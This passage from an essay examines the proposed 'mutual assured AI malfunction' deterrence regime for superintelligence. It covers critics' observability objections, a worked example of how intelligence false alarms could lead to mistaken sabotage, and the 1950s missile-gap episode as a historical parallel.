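*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would allow another to gain control of the world through AI, so any country that tried would face sabotage. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then use cyberattacks to disrupt the training of models, and finally bomb data centres. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage could discourage every country from racing ahead, and suggests ways to limit a confrontation, including inspections and building data centres far from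 cities.

The proposal has an advantage over a simple race, because governments may negotiate if they know that a reckless project will provoke sabotage. A cyberattack that ruined a training run would also do much less harm than a war, even if the attack was based on a mistake.

Critics doubt that governments could see enough of their rivals' progress for this to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a country could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack over one that had not occurred. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether the point that would justify sabotage is clear enough and whether sabotage would stop a determined rival. No known sign that another country is close to superintelligence is as clear as a nuclear strike would have been during the Cold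 War.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments face 1,000 occasions on which a rival might be close to superintelligence, and that the rival really is close in 20 of them. Their intelligence agencies correctly raise the alarm in 16 of the 20, but also raise it by mistake in 49 of the other 980. Although these agencies are fairly good, with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, just 16 of their 65 alarms, or about 25%, are right. A government that thinks a miss is four times as bad as an unjustified attack would attack whenever it put the chance that the rival was close above 20%. It would therefore attack after every alarm, and be wrong about three times out of four.

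The target might retaliate, which raises C_false for the attacker. Fear of sabotage might also lead each country to hide its research or spread it across many sites. That would make its intentions harder to judge and could produce more false alarms.

### The missile gap

The United States made a mistake of this kind in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 had shown that the Soviets could build powerful rockets. That December, American intelligence estimated that they could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

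The missile gap actually favoured America. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence reduce its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably lower.

Several causes of that error have counterparts in AI. Sputnik was a real achievement, but people inferred too much from it about how many missiles the Soviets had, much as someone might infer from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI can do everything else. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. Evidence from secret spy flights made President Eisenhower doubt the gap, but he couldn't publish it without revealing the flights. Anthropic's redactions put METR in a similar position.

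The comparison also gives some reason for hope, because the false belief led to more weapons and not to a pre-emptive attack. But that is one case, and the United States already had a large force of nuclear bombers, which gave it time to wait. A government that expected a rival's AI to become unstoppable within months might not think it had time. The belief in a missile gap also had lasting effects. Even after evidence disproved it, the United States continued to expand its missile force and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

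Satellites could settle the argument because missiles and launch sites are visible from above. Analysts can also use satellite images to find data centres and help estimate their power use, but the images can't show whether people or AI systems are doing the research inside, or whether each model is speeding up work on the next. An inspector would need the laboratory's own records for that, including the kind of details that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.
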